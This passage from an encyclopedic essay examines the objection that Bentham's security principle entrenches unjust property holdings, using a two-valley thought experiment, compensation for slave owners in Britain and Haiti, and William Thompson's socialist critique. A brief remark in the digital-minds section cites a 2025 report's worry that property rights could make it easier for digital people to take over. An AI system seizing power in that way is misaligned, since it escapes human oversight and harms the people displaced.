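# The objection that protecting expectations entrenches unjust or arbitrary property holdings

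## The argument from security and the objection to it

The argument from security defends existing property on the ground that people plan their lives around what they own, so a government that upsets those plans to spread wealth more evenly will cause more unhappiness than it relieves. Because the argument's premises do not concern how owners acquired their property, critics object that it would protect any distribution, including one that resulted from conquest, slavery, exploitation or luck. A *holding*, in this dispute, is whatever a person owns under the law in force, whether or not anyone acquired it justly.

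The classic statement is by Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), an English jurist and the philosopher most closely associated with the beginnings of utilitarianism, the view that the right law or action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015), his Genevan editor, Étienne Dumont, compiled a French version of the text from early manuscripts and published it in 1802, and Richard Hildreth translated it into English in 1840. Some of the phrasing may therefore be Dumont's, but the doctrine is Bentham's, and he was still refining it in 1829.

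### What Bentham meant by security

Bentham, in *Principles of the Civil Code*, gives the civil law four aims: subsistence, abundance, equality and security. Subsistence is enough to live on, and abundance is a surplus. Equality concerns how evenly people share, and security is protection against harm to one's person, honour, property or condition in life. He considers security the principal aim because it is the only one that necessarily concerns the future. People can have enough to eat or own equal shares today without any assurance about tomorrow, but being secure today includes being protected against future harm.

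Bentham writes that subsistence and security are "like life itself", while abundance and equality are ornaments. In practice, security takes priority even over subsistence, since a legislator who guarantees farmers their crops has probably done enough to get people fed. Equality comes last, and the law should favour it only where this does not disturb existing expectations.

This ranking needs an argument, because utilitarianism on its face favours equalising wealth. Bentham accepted that an extra pound does more for a poor man than for a rich one. He did not recommend equal division, because he held that people also feel pleasure and pain in advance, so guarding them against loss today is not enough. He calls expectation "a chain which unites our present and our future existence", and without it nobody could form a general plan of conduct.

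Bentham holds that property is nothing more than expectation backed by law. Physical possession can't be what makes a thing property, because I may own a piece of cloth in the Indies while the coat on my back belongs to someone else. Without law, a hunter who has killed a deer can count on keeping it only while his cave stays hidden and he is stronger than his rivals. Law makes this expectation far more secure. The *Principles of the Civil Code* compares the change to a thread becoming a cable.

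Taking someone's property then does four kinds of harm, which Bentham lists in order:

1. The owner no longer has the thing.
2. The owner suffers the pain of losing it. He had built plans on it, and had perhaps put years of work and saving into it.
3. Owners fear further losses, and hide or hoard what they would otherwise enjoy.
4. People work less, because they doubt that they will keep what they produce.

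The second harm is *disappointment*, the loss a person suffers when an expectation is defeated, over and above the loss of the thing itself. The third is *alarm*, the fear that other owners feel when one person's property is taken. The fourth, the decline of industry, follows from alarm. After one seizure a few timid people are discouraged, after a second the prudent start to cut back their businesses, and after enough of them the field of industry "becomes at last a desert". Bentham supports this by contrasting the provinces of the Ottoman Empire, which he describes with open contempt, with the settled coast of North America. The contrast illustrates the mechanism well enough, but it can't show how much alarm any particular taking would cause.

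Bentham distinguishes an unforeseeable attack on property from a fixed and regular deduction such as a tax. Even when both take the same sum from the owner, the expected deduction causes no alarm. He was therefore not arguing against taxation, and a reader who takes him for a libertarian will misunderstand the dispute.

Bentham concludes that the legislator "ought to maintain the distribution which is actually established", a line critics quote against him. He applies this to every existing distribution, including those in America, where the man who works the land owns it; England, where he rents it; Hungary, where the law ties him to it; and Russia, where he is a slave. Bentham grants that these arrangements do not yield equal amounts of happiness, but he holds that the legislator should preserve all four. The *security principle* is the general rule that law should protect people's settled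 expectations of keeping what they hold, even when that means less equality.

### The argument in steps

Bentham never set the reasoning out as a numbered argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. People plan around what they expect to keep, and the law in force largely determines what they expect to keep.
2. Taking a holding therefore causes disappointment in the loser and alarm among other owners, on top of the loss of the thing.
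3. The person who receives the holding gains only the thing. He had not been counting on it, so there was no disappointment for the transfer to spare him.
4. **The harm of a taking does not depend on how the holding arose.**
5. So takings that aim at equality generally do more harm than good, whatever the history of the holdings.
6. The legislator should do whatever produces the most happiness, and so should maintain the distribution that exists.

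Premise 3 rests on the claim, made in the *Principles of the Civil Code*, that losing a quarter of one's fortune takes away more happiness than doubling it would add. Bentham offers no measurement for this, and he concedes that when the loser is the richer party, the gain in equality makes up for part of the harm. The argument therefore depends heavily on alarm, since a single transfer from a very rich man to a very poor one might well increase total happiness if nobody else heard of it.

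The objection attacks premise 4, which contains two claims. The psychological claim is that an owner whose grandfather stole the farm feels its loss as keenly as an owner whose grandfather bought it, and that the neighbours are just as easily frightened. The moral claim is that the legislator should give the two losses equal weight because they are equally painful. A critic can accept the first claim and still deny the second.

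### Two valleys

Suppose there are two valleys, each with 1,000 families. In each, 100 families own all the farmland and the other 900 rent from them. The soil, the rents and the owners' plans for their children are the same in both. In the first valley, the owners' grandparents bought the land from willing sellers at a fair price. In the second, the owners' grandparents drove the farmers off by force and set up a government that registered the land in their names. Today's owners took no part in the seizure, but many of their tenants are grandchildren of the people who lost the land.

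Someone now proposes to transfer half the land to the tenants without compensation. The figures below are invented, use arbitrary units of happiness, and are the same for both valleys.

| Effect of the transfer | Families affected | Per family | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants gain land | 900 | +2 | +1,800 |
| Owners have less land | 100 | −10 | −1,000 |
| Owners suffer disappointment | 100 | −8 | −800 |
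| Alarm: people save and invest less | 1,000 | −1 | −1,000 |
| **Net effect** | | | **−1,000** |

The first two rows alone show a net gain of 800 units from the transfer. Disappointment cancels that gain exactly, and alarm makes the transfer a net loss. The table has no row for what the grandparents did, so a legislator who follows the security principle leaves the land with its current holders in both valleys.

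The result depends on the date, though. On the eve of the conquest, the same principle would have forbidden it, because the farmers then on the land fully expected to stay. Bentham condemns Rome's colonies for stripping the lawful owners of conquered countries, and he calls the overthrow of property by conquest a great calamity, though one that time can soften and even repair. In the first months after the seizure, with the evicted families camped at the valley's edge, his reasoning might well have favoured giving the land back. A generation later, the new holders are the ones who expect to keep it. One uncomfortable consequence is that a dispossessed people keep some claim on the legislator while they hope to return, but lose it if they despair and make other plans.

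Bentham comes close to saying this in an appendix against forced equalisation. He imagines levellers taking owners' property year after year until the original proprietors are gone and nobody can repair the injustice done to them. Then, he writes, justice "will have become indifferent". He meant this as a warning about levellers, but it describes the second valley just as well.

Bentham also answered the objection. Defenders of confiscation, he reports, say that most great fortunes began in injustice, so seizing them only returns to the public what was stolen from it. He replies that this presumes the crime instead of proving it, and he compares stripping the great proprietors because some ancestor acquired his wealth unjustly to bombarding a city because it may shelter a few thieves. This is a strong reply to wholesale confiscation, and any scheme for returning property has to answer it.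 But it does not apply to the second valley, where everyone knows who took the land and from whom. Bentham allows fines on offenders and compensation for the people they injure, but the present owners are not offenders. Neither remedy covers the case, so under the security principle the owners keep the land by default.

In old age Bentham recast the rule as the "disappointment-prevention principle". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this principle gives the security of *legitimate* expectations priority over other ends, with exceptions for taxation and for emergencies such as war or famine. A legitimate expectation is one that others have a moral or legal reason to respect. If "legitimate" means only that the law backs the expectation, the owners in both valleys qualify and premise 4 stands. But premise 4 fails if the word means that the expectation is morally sound, because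 somebody then has to look into the history of the land.

### Three complaints

Critics of the security principle tend to run three complaints together, and a reply to one often leaves the other two standing.

The two valleys illustrate the objection about origins. Two sets of holdings can match in every present respect but differ in whether anyone had a right to them, and a legislator who looks only at present expectations will miss the difference. John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, starts instead from how property was acquired. For Mill, the essence of property is a person's right to what he or she has produced, or has received from the producer by gift or fair agreement, "without force or fraud". On that definition, the second valley's owners have a doubtful claim from the outset, however settled their plans.

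A critic can object to the *baseline*, the distribution against which people measure gains, losses and takings, even where nobody used force. Suppose that in the first valley, when the grandparents bought their farms, the law barred tenants from owning land. The sales were peaceful, but the law affected who could buy and at what price. Someone now proposes to compensate the tenants' families, and the owners answer that this would disappoint their expectations. Those expectations came from the disputed law, so they can hardly count as independent evidence in its favour. Bentham says that the legislator owes respect to an expectation "which he has himself produced", and he considered this a strength of the theory.

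Bentham also uses different baselines for owners and for the poor. He measures owners' losses from what they now hold. In the *Principles of the Civil Code*, he answers the charge that property law oppresses people who have no property by comparing the poor man with a savage living from day to day, and concludes that the law has made the poor man better off. A critic will ask why he compares the poor man with someone living without any law, rather than with someone living under better laws. Bentham's partial answer is that some expectations existed before any legislation, so the first laws had something to work from. But he calls that early property "feeble", and it could not support the detailed holdings of a modern economy.

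Another complaint is that protecting expectations makes the existing distribution permanent. Even if the first valley's sales and laws were fair, a legislator who must always maintain the distribution that exists will treat each day's holdings as the next day's baseline, and the 900 tenant families may remain tenants for ever. In his writing, Bentham is less rigid than this. He suggests that a law against people's present expectations should take effect at a distant date, so that the living notice no change and the young grow up prepared for it. He also expected trade and inheritance to break up large estates without any seizure. Whether they do is a matter of fact, so the complaint about permanence is the one most open to evidence. Figures on how fast fortunes disperse would help to test it, but they would not answer the complaint about origins.

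Three traditions have raised the objection, and their aims differ. Socialists hold that private ownership of land and industry leaves everyone else dependent on the owners, so that security for the owners means insecurity for the rest. Egalitarians hold that people have equal claims to a fair share of what society makes possible, and that an expectation of keeping more than that share carries little weight if unfair rules produced it. Writers in the rectificatory tradition may accept both private property and inequality, but they demand *rectification*, which means putting right a past wrongful taking through return, compensation or another remedy. A strict rectifier would therefore leave the first valley, as originally described, unchanged, while most socialists would want to change both valleys.

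### Digital minds

A *digital mind* is a possible computer-based mind whose interests matter morally in their own right. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss machines with conscious experiences, desires and the capacity to reason and decide for themselves. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, count any computer system capable of subjective experience as a digital mind. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, instead uses observable traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, and leaves open whether systems with these traits have any experience. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that even an AI without sentience could in principle be a person with valid claims of its own. A *super-beneficiary* is a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than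 a human can. Shulman and Bostrom coined the term to replace the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out that they sometimes shift from discussing the efficiency of one such being to discussing the number of digital minds, which is a separate reason why human claims might be outweighed.

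Digital minds have entered an old argument about land and inheritance because they would arrive in a world where humans already own nearly everything. The 67 specialists whom Caviola and Saad surveyed gave a median probability of 20% that digital minds will exist by 2030 and 50% by 2050, though the sample probably over-represents people who take the idea seriously. Most of them doubted that super-beneficiaries would account for much of the total welfare in the first ten years. If super-beneficiaries arrive, a simple utilitarian calculation would have humans hand over everything, as Shulman and Bostrom observe. The security principle is the traditional way to protect present owners from such calculations. Bentham rejected reformers who would "torment the living" for the sake of people who may never be born. That reply no longer applies once digital minds exist, and their position starts to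 resemble that of a child born to tenants in one of the valleys, who finds the land already taken. The law could also make digital minds owners, with expectations of their own for the security principle to protect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a case for letting digital people hold property and make contracts, along with a danger that some such rights would make it easier for them to take over.

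## Slavery and serfdom as test cases

The disputed holding in the two valleys was farmland, but Bentham's list of distributions that a legislator should preserve also includes Russia, where the holding is the farm worker himself. The objection to the security principle is strongest here because the injustice is obvious without tracing a title back three generations. Yet the principle's reasoning applies to slaves exactly as it does to fields. A planter who has borrowed against his slaves and promised a share of them to each of his children has planned his life around them, and he will suffer disappointment if the law sets them free.

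### Bentham's timetable

Bentham wanted slavery to end. In a chapter on slavery in the *Principles of the Civil Code*, he counts anyone obliged to serve without a time limit as a slave, including Russian serfs as well as the slaves of the American South. He grants that people who have never known freedom may feel the lack of it less than their sympathisers suppose, but he sets this aside as speculation because no free person chooses slavery and every slave wants to leave it. He thinks the good and evil of slavery might nearly balance if each master had only one slave. But masters own slaves by the hundred and the thousand, so the slaves would clearly gain more from freedom than the masters would lose.

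Bentham's economic argument against slavery relies on the slave's lack of security. A slave who works harder only raises what his master will demand of him, and a slave who saves may lose the money to his master's agents. Most slaves therefore have "no to-morrow", and hide what they own or spend it at once. Bentham expects free workers to produce enough extra to outweigh the masters' loss.

Bentham recommends gradual emancipation, even though these arguments seem to call for an immediate one. He says that the legislator should pay the same attention to property rights here as in correcting any other inequality, and he looks for moments when the owner has few expectations to disappoint. A slave may buy his freedom at a price that he and his master agree on. Bentham is wary of a price fixed by law, because a master who opposed the sale would keep the slave too poor to pay it. If an owner dies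 without direct heirs, his slaves go free. When there are direct heirs, a lottery frees a tenth of the slaves, and the heir will scarcely feel the loss because he did not yet know what his inheritance was worth.

The lottery would free slaves slowly. If an estate changed hands every 25 years and the number of slaves on it otherwise stayed level, about 66% of them would still be slaves after a century (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), and the share would not fall below half until the seventh succession, in year 175. Bentham meant the lottery to work alongside his other methods, so his full plan would be faster than this. Still, each time the lottery was held, it would leave nine in ten slaves enslaved to spare the heir a loss that he would hardly notice.

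Bentham's reasoning leaves out the harm that delay does to slaves. He counts what they would gain from freedom, but he bases the timetable on the owners' expectations. The law has never given the slave any expectation of freedom, so another 25 years of slavery causes him no disappointment in Bentham's sense. His expectations are low because of an earlier injustice, yet in this calculation they become a reason why he can wait.

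The Bentham scholar Fred Rosen offers a more favourable reading, which Skelton summarises in a review of *Utilitarianism and Empire*. Rosen points to a letter Bentham published in June 1789, in which he wanted the slave trade to end without compensation for the traders. Rosen argues that Bentham favoured gradual emancipation for the slaves' own protection, since they would need subsistence and security under some new economic system.

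The published chapter gives this partial support. Bentham does fear putting people in situations "for which they were not fitted", but he also wants emancipation to be, as far as possible, advantageous to the master. Concern for the freed people would justify giving them land or a guaranteed wage during the change, but it is hard to see how it could justify making them buy their freedom. There were also alternatives to gradualism. Ottobah Cugoano, who had been a slave in Grenada, called in 1787 for immediate abolition with no payment to slaveholders.

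### Britain pays the owners

Elsewhere in the *Principles*, Bentham insists that in all reforms "the indemnity should be complete". He was writing about officials whose posts a government abolishes. Parliament reasoned in much the same way about compensating slave owners in 1833, whether or not any minister took the idea from him.

The preamble to the *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* (Irish Statute Book) declares it "just and expedient" to free the slaves, and proposes reasonable compensation for the people who would lose their services. Section 24 authorised the Treasury to borrow up to £20 million to pay this compensation. The History of Parliament's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (2024) reports that this sum equalled 40% of government spending in 1833 and that the former slaves received no compensation. Researchers at University College London have documented awards to 46,000 slave-owners, according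 to their case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. If the whole £20 million went to these owners, the average award was about £435.

The owners also received labour. On 1 August 1834, every registered slave aged six or over became an "apprenticed labourer", bound to the same master. Field workers owed him up to 45 hours a week until August 1840, and other apprentices had to serve until August 1838. The master could sell his right to this labour or leave it in his will. An apprentice could buy an early discharge, even against the master's wishes, by paying the appraised value of the remaining service. A worker whom Parliament had declared free might therefore have to pay his master for a loss that the Treasury was also compensating.

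At the time, *Abolition of Negro Slavery*, an article in the magazine *Monthly Repository*, argued that if the owners were to receive £20 million, no pretext remained for keeping anyone in bondage for the master's profit. Apprenticeship ended up lasting four years for everyone, according to Beauvois's *Compensation as a Driving Force for Abolition*, a comparative history of abolition in the Americas.

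Beauvois treats forced labour as a form of compensation, alongside money and land, and observes that people at the time regarded the owners as the injured party. The security principle leads to the same view, because compensation makes up for defeated expectations and only the owners had expectations that the law had backed.

Beauvois also supplies the best practical defence of the payments, that compensation helped to bring about abolition. Parliament included it partly to appease the pro-slavery lobby, and without it the slaves might have waited longer for freedom. That may well be right, but it does not show that slaveholders had a claim to the money, just as paying a ransom to free a hostage does not show that the kidnapper had a claim to it.

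### Haiti pays France

In Haiti, the former slaves had to pay the compensation. According to *Haiti’s independence debt. The slave as a unit of account (1794-1922)*, a history by the French national library (BnF), more than 450,000 people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue gained their freedom in 1793, and the government in Paris ratified this the next year without compensating the owners. Napoleon later sent an army to restore slavery. The islanders defeated the army and declared independence as Haiti on 1 January 1804.

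On 17 April 1825, Charles X of France decreed that he would recognise Haiti's independence in return for 150 million francs, in five annual instalments. The stated purpose of the money was "to indemnify the former colonists", and the French envoy's instructions described his mission as "not a negotiation", according to WLRN (2025), a Florida public radio station. The envoy brought 14 warships and about 500 cannon. President Jean-Pierre Boyer accepted in July.

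A French commission then set the awards at a tenth of what the colonists' property had been worth in 1789. A claimant who lacked documents for his estate could list his slaves instead. The commission valued them at 2,000 to 4,500 francs each, depending on their work, and awarded a tenth of that. An earlier Haitian president, Alexandre Pétion, had been willing to discuss compensation for land but not for slaves, because France itself had freed them. BnF notes that the commission ignored this condition.

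*The Odious Haitian Independence Debt* (Oosterlinck, Panizza and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the indemnity came to about 270% of Haiti's annual output. To pay the first instalment, Haiti borrowed 30 million francs in Paris but received only 24 million after the banks took their commissions. France cut the indemnity to 90 million francs in 1838, but servicing the foreign debt still took half of the Haitian state's revenue between 1838 and 1844. Haiti paid off the indemnity in 1878 with another French loan, which it finished repaying in 1921–22. A *New York Times* investigation put the likely total paid at 112 million francs, according to the Wilson Center. The compensation went to some 8,000 former colonists or, more often, their heirs and assignees. Many came from important aristocratic families, and some sat in the French legislature. On the decree's bicentenary, speakers at a UN forum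 called for restitution, according to UN News' *How Haiti paid for its freedom* (2025).

A follower of Bentham could reasonably say that critics can blame none of this on the security principle. By 1825 the Haitians had been free for a generation, and their state had taken over most of the old estates. Bentham thought that time could repair the damage of a conquest, and on that reasoning the new holders had the better claim to be left alone.

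But the colonists had expectations too, because France had never stopped treating Haiti as a rebel colony. They still owned the plantations under French law, but under the Haitian constitution the state had confiscated them. If property is expectation backed by law, somebody has to decide which law counts, and the security principle doesn't tell us how. Henri Christophe, who ruled northern Haiti until 1820, raised the moral question directly when he asked whether the colonists wished "to be recompensed for the loss of our persons".

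### The American exception

Planters in the southern United States received nothing for their slaves after losing the Civil War, although Congress had paid owners in the District of Columbia in 1862. The table compares the South with four other abolitions, using Beauvois's figures for populations and payments. The amounts per person are the payments divided by the populations, and the Danish amount is rough.

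| Place and date of abolition | Enslaved people | Money to owners | Per enslaved person | Forced labour after abolition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British colonies, 1834 | 666,700 | £20.0m | £30 | 4 years |
| French colonies, 1848 | 214,100 | £5.0m | £23 | None listed |
| Saint-Domingue, 1793–94 | 465,400 | £3.6m, paid later by Haiti | £8 | None listed |
| Danish colonies, 1847 | 26,900 | £0.2m | £7 | 1 year (the law said 12) |
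| Southern United States, 1865 | 3,954,100 | None | None | None listed |

Owners received no payment in the American case, but abolition there did little more for the people who had been slaves. Binder, in *The Slavery of Emancipation*, borrows a Confederate general's phrase to say that the Thirteenth Amendment guaranteed them "nothing but freedom", though he admits that this is too simple. Europe's serfs also received no compensation when serfdom ended, while their former lords often gained financially.

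### Did other owners take fright?

The main reply to this objection is that taking property from some owners alarms the rest. Bentham asks how the legislator can strip one party of its property "without attacking the security of all". If Parliament can take a man's slaves this year, a mill-owner may wonder whether it will take his mill next year.

Bentham develops the point when he discusses laws that force down the rate of interest. He argues that a legislator who takes a fifth of the lenders' income needs a reason for not taking another fifth, and that any such reason would also have counted against taking the first. This is a good argument about quantities, since no principle separates taking one fifth from taking two, but it works much less well for slavery. The reason for abolition is that one person cannot rightly own another. That reason covers all slaves but doesn't extend to fields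 or mills, so an owner can know in advance where the correction will stop.

Bentham seems to have seen this. In the chapter on slavery, he tells landowners that they "need not be alarmed" by emancipation, because people who own the soil have a natural power over people who live by their labour. He adds that some Polish landowners freed all their serfs at once, and their land then rose in value every year. These landowners acted by choice, so the example does not show how owners react to compulsion, but it does count against his warning that sudden emancipation brings ruin.

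It is harder to establish whether other owners did come to fear for their property. A proper test would compare land prices, interest rates and investment in places that freed slaves without compensation with those in similar places that paid. The historical cases don't allow this comparison. Britain paid slave owners £20 million, so a defender of Bentham can attribute any calm after 1834 to the compensation. Slave owners in the American South received nothing, but the South had also just lost a war, and a fall in its land prices could have many causes. France in 1794 was seizing property at home as well as freeing slaves abroad, so either policy could have alarmed owners.

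The United States freed nearly four million enslaved people but left most of the land with the planters, and slaveholders in the British colonies also kept their estates. Neither country went on to confiscate property generally. This is fair evidence that a government can correct one kind of holding and stop there, though it does not show how frightened owners were at the time.

One detail from France partly supports Bentham. Oosterlinck and colleagues report that many people there compared the colonists' indemnity with the billion francs the state had granted to nobles who lost their estates in the Revolution. So owners of one kind of property, or their political allies, did watch how the state treated owners of another.

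The result also depends on whose fear is counted. In the British colonies, about four people in five were slaves. On Bentham's own account they lived in constant insecurity, and abolition would relieve that fear while creating some among the owners. The valley table lists alarm only as a harm of change, but a table for a slave colony would also have to include the alarm caused by leaving slavery in place, which would probably be greater.

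### Security of the person

That thought leads to the most charitable interpretation of Bentham, which P. J. Kelly (1990) offers in *Utilitarianism and Distributive Justice*. Kelly draws on Bentham's unpublished writings and presents him as a liberal theorist of justice with egalitarian leanings. On this reading, civil law aims to secure for each citizen the material and political conditions for pursuing a good life in cooperation with others. It does this through entitlements that protect a person's body, possessions, reputation and condition in life. The legislator promotes happiness indirectly by maintaining these entitlements, rather than by adding up happiness afresh each time someone proposes a change.

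If that is what security means, owning people violates it. Nobody can form a plan of life while someone else controls his body and labour indefinitely. The slaveholder's expectation may be as strong as any other, but it is an expectation of denying other people what the principle exists to protect. Bentham's definition of security covers the person as well as property, and his remarks about slaves having no tomorrow fit Kelly's account well. A theory of property as expectation also does not commit anyone to defending slavery. In *Richard Hildreth's Theory of Morals, Part Three*, Hildreth, Bentham's American translator, follows him on property but still condemns slavery. Bentham's remark about Russia is harder to reconcile with Kelly's reading.

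Whether this reading saves the principle depends on why each person gets the protection. One answer is that slavery produces more insecurity than it prevents. That keeps the theory purely utilitarian, but it makes the wrongness of slavery depend on how many people are enslaved. In the northern United States, where only about 2% of the population were slaves when abolition began, the insecurity produced and the insecurity prevented might be nearly equal. Bentham's hesitation over a society with one slave to each master shows that he understood this kind of calculation could fail to condemn slavery.

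The other answer is that everyone has a claim to these basic conditions, whatever the balance of utility. On this view, slavery is wrong everywhere. But the legislator must then rank a person's claim to his own body above an owner's claim to it before he weighs anybody's disappointment, and that ranking is a theory of justice. Bentham had hoped to do without a separate theory of justice. In his chapter on security and equality, he says that justice properly means maintaining the actual distribution.

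A defender of Kelly's reading can reply that the entitlements ultimately rest on happiness, since people can plan with confidence only if the law protects everyone's basic conditions. This is true of society as a whole, but masters in slave societies could plan with confidence for a very long time, and the insecurity fell mainly on the slaves. To justify equal protection, the defender has to assume that each person's security matters equally and that no one may gain security by taking it from someone else. The argument from expectations does not supply this assumption, though it seems modest and correct.

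The repair also applies to fewer cases than it first appears to. It rules out slavery because of what the slaveholder owns, regardless of how he acquired it. The families who hold the second valley own only land, so the repair does not affect their claim, and their grandparents' violence still does not count against it. The principle might extend further if it covers the material conditions Kelly mentions. A freed man with no land, in a colony where his old master owns all of it, may lack the means to pursue any plan of his own. If so, security becomes a reason for dividing the estate and can no longer be a general defence of existing holdings. If freedom alone is enough, emancipation leaves the freed man looking for work on the landowners' land, as Bentham assured them it would.

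## The socialist version: security for owners and insecurity for workers

Early British socialists complained that the law secured what landlords and employers held while leaving workers with no security in what they made. They thought ordinary labourers, though never enslaved, were in much the same position as a freed man who looks for work on his old master's land. He can turn down any particular job, but he has to accept somebody's terms if he wants to eat.

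William Thompson (1775–1833), a wealthy Irish landowner and friend of Bentham, gave this complaint its fullest early statement in *An Inquiry into the Principles of the Distribution of Wealth* (1824). He wrote much of the book during and just after a three-month stay at Bentham's house in 1822, and Bentham once described him as a disciple, according to Kaswan (2008) in *Happiness, Well-Being, and William Thompson's Social(ist) Utilitarianism*. Thompson accepts Bentham's test of the greatest happiness and agrees that people will not work hard without security, but he disputes whose security the law protects.

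### Thompson's argument

Bentham held that a forced transfer hurts the loser more than it pleases the gainer. Thompson agrees, but his typical loser is a labourer who has grown some corn, while Bentham's is a proprietor. The corn would feed the labourer and the man who takes it equally well, so Thompson looks for the difference mainly in the later effects Bentham described, alarm and declining industry. But Thompson values security because it encourages production, so his argument protects people as producers and gives no special standing to mere possession.

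That change limits how much inequality security can justify. Thompson imagines a country where enough hats for one or two per person appear every year without anyone's labour. He argues that nobody could defend giving some people a dozen hats and others none, because the extra hats bring almost no pleasure and going without one may damage a person's health. But real hats take work, and hatters will stop making them if they can't keep or sell them. Thompson concludes that the law must tolerate the inequality that results from letting producers keep what they make, but should tolerate no other kind.

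Thompson then argues that security must be equal to count as a general good. If it is valuable because it encourages people to produce, a weaver needs it as much as a mill-owner does, and a government that protects only the mill-owner can't claim to be promoting the happiness of the whole community. He writes that people had worshipped "the security of a few" under the name of security, and that it rested on the plunder of the many. He accuses its defenders of "protecting mere possession however acquired" while overlooking violence against the livelihoods of the poor.

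Slavery is Thompson's clearest case. The slave and the owner both have an interest in controlling their own labour, whereas if the slave were an ox, only the owner's security would need considering. No law can give the owner what he expects from the slave and also give the slave control of himself. Thompson concludes that the lesser claim must give way to the greater. He would still compensate the losing party, slave-owners included, where this does no greater harm.

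A wage labourer is free to refuse an offer, but the land, buildings, tools and materials he needs belong to other people. Thompson calls his predicament "the indirect compulsion of want extorting a species of voluntary acquiescence". If the labourer must accept any terms to eat, he has no security in what he produces, because somebody else decides how much of it he keeps. Thompson classes this loss with theft and taxation, and expects it to discourage work in the same way. He therefore calls the existing system one of unequal security, which protects owners at the expense of the people who work for them.

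### The three rules

Thompson sums up his position in three "natural laws of distribution", though they are really recommendations:

1. People should be free to choose what work they do and how long they go on doing it.
2. "All the products of labour" should be "secured to the producers of them".
3. People should exchange products freely, and only for something they accept as a satisfactory equivalent.

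A mill-owner could accept free labour and voluntary exchange without changing anything, because his workers chose the job, may leave it, and agreed to exchange their labour for a wage. Only the rule on products turns his profit into a taking, because it implies that the cloth belonged to the weavers. Without that rule, the workers could still complain that hunger forced them to accept bad terms. But higher wages or better poor relief might answer that complaint, and it would not follow that the mill-owner had taken anything of theirs.

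Thompson compares two ways of pricing the use of capital to show how much owners take. By the capitalist's measure, the owner keeps all the extra output that his machinery makes possible, and the labourer gets only what he could have made without it. By the labourer's measure, the owner receives enough to replace his capital as it wears out, plus pay for his trouble that lets him live as comfortably as the workers. Thompson thinks actual payments fall somewhere between the two. He gives the example of a mechanic earning £30 a year.

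| What the mechanic pays for each year | Actual payment | By the labourer's measure |
|---|---|---|
| A house that cost £50 | 100s | 15–25s |
| The employer's capital of £50 | 200s | 50s |
| **Total** | **300s (£15)** | **65–75s** |

Thompson concludes that owners take at least half of the mechanic's product. His arithmetic is shaky, because he first gives £30 as what the mechanic earns and later treats it as the value of everything the mechanic makes. If the £10 profit comes on top of a £30 wage, the product is worth £40 and the owners' £15 is 37.5% of it.

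Under the labourer's measure, owners also receive nothing for risk or for waiting. Someone who saved for ten years to build a house to let would get back its cost and a small fee, and a defender of profit will doubt that many people would build on those terms. Thompson answers that workers who kept what they produced would accumulate their own capital, so few would need to rent anybody else's.

Kaswan notes in *An Equality of Security* that the legal scholar Anton Menger later credited Thompson with originating the theory of surplus value. On this theory, profit comes from the value workers add beyond their wages.

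Despite his talk of plunder, Thompson rules out confiscation. He wants to abolish monopolies, guild privileges and other legal restraints on work, and to spread knowledge among labourers. If this does not lower profits, he writes, nothing else should be used to lower them, because the only remaining means is force, which would destroy production. He therefore accepts Bentham's warning about seizures, and denies only that it shows existing property to be good for everyone's security.

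### Why disappointment favours owners

On Thompson's figures, the mechanic pays £15 a year for capital when he ought to pay at most £3 15s. The difference of £11 5s is more than a third of his earnings, but he grew up expecting to pay it and so suffers no disappointment. If a new law cut his payments to the lower figure, an owner who supplied houses and workshops to 100 such men would lose £1,125 a year, and he may have counted on all of it. A legislator who weighs defeated expectations would record great harm to the owner and no disappointment prevented among the mechanics.

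The mechanics' gain still counts, since Bentham includes the money itself in his reckoning. The bias comes from the extra weight he gives to disappointment, which only people who already expect something can suffer.

Bentham's tolerance of regular taxes strengthens the socialist objection. Bentham writes that an owner who knows of a levy in advance feels a lesser pain instead of disappointment. But an employer's share of the product can be just as fixed and foreseeable, so the same reasoning implies that a worker's loss matters less the more regularly he loses part of what he makes.

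Thompson's attack on monopolies is another case. Thompson considers a law that forbids a hatter to make hats worse than one that takes his hats, because a hatter who has lost a hat can make another. But a man who never made a hat has none to lose, and after a generation, when his son may not even think of taking up the trade, the exclusion is complete and causes no disappointment.

Thompson had met a version of this reasoning among people who defended small levies on the poor. They argued that the poor were used to going without, and that this reconciled them to the loss. He replies that habit must equally have dulled the enjoyment of the rich, so it should be "left out of the question". He also calculates that if 1,000 poor people lose a shilling each, and each suffers only a tenth as much as a rich man who loses 1,000 shillings, together they suffer 100 times as much as he does. The figure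 of a tenth is Thompson's guess, but his point about habit applies beyond small levies, since much of what an owner expects also comes from habit.

Kaswan suggests in a 2008 paper that Bentham's idea of security suits investors better than producers. Kaswan grants that workers expect their pay, but Bentham opposed any minimum wage and was content to let the market set wages. Bentham did support taxing the rich to keep destitute people alive, because he thought the pain of death was always worse than a rich man's disappointment at losing part of his surplus. His theory has more trouble justifying a change in the rules that would make a labourer with food and shelter much better off.

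A follower of Bentham could answer that expectations change, and that if workers come to count on higher wages, the law should protect those expectations too. This is true, but protecting expectations then gives owners a reason to discourage workers from hoping for more. It also makes the strength of a person's claim depend partly on upbringing, so a pauper's child who has learned to want little would get little protection. Quinn (1997), in *The Fallacy of Non-Interference*, finds that Bentham took poor people's interests to be formed by their families and upbringing.

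Bentham proposed some measures to reduce inequality, including limited taxes and changes to inheritance law. In later work, Quinn concluded that Bentham's proposals for promoting equality without harming security left large structural inequalities intact. On Quinn's reading, Bentham favoured equal distribution in ideal theory but held back from taxing the rich to achieve it, because he believed that economic growth depends on people being able to become richer than their competitors and stay richer. Thompson's labourer would therefore face much the same owners after Bentham's reforms as before.

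### Marx and Mill

Thompson blames force and unjust laws for the labourer's lack of capital, but he gives little of the history. Karl Marx supplied a history in the last part of the first volume of *Capital* (1867), under the heading "so-called primitive accumulation". He argued that force had played the greater part in dividing owners from workers. Defenders of capital said instead that thrifty people had once saved while idle people spent, and that the descendants of the idle had worked for the descendants of the thrifty ever since.

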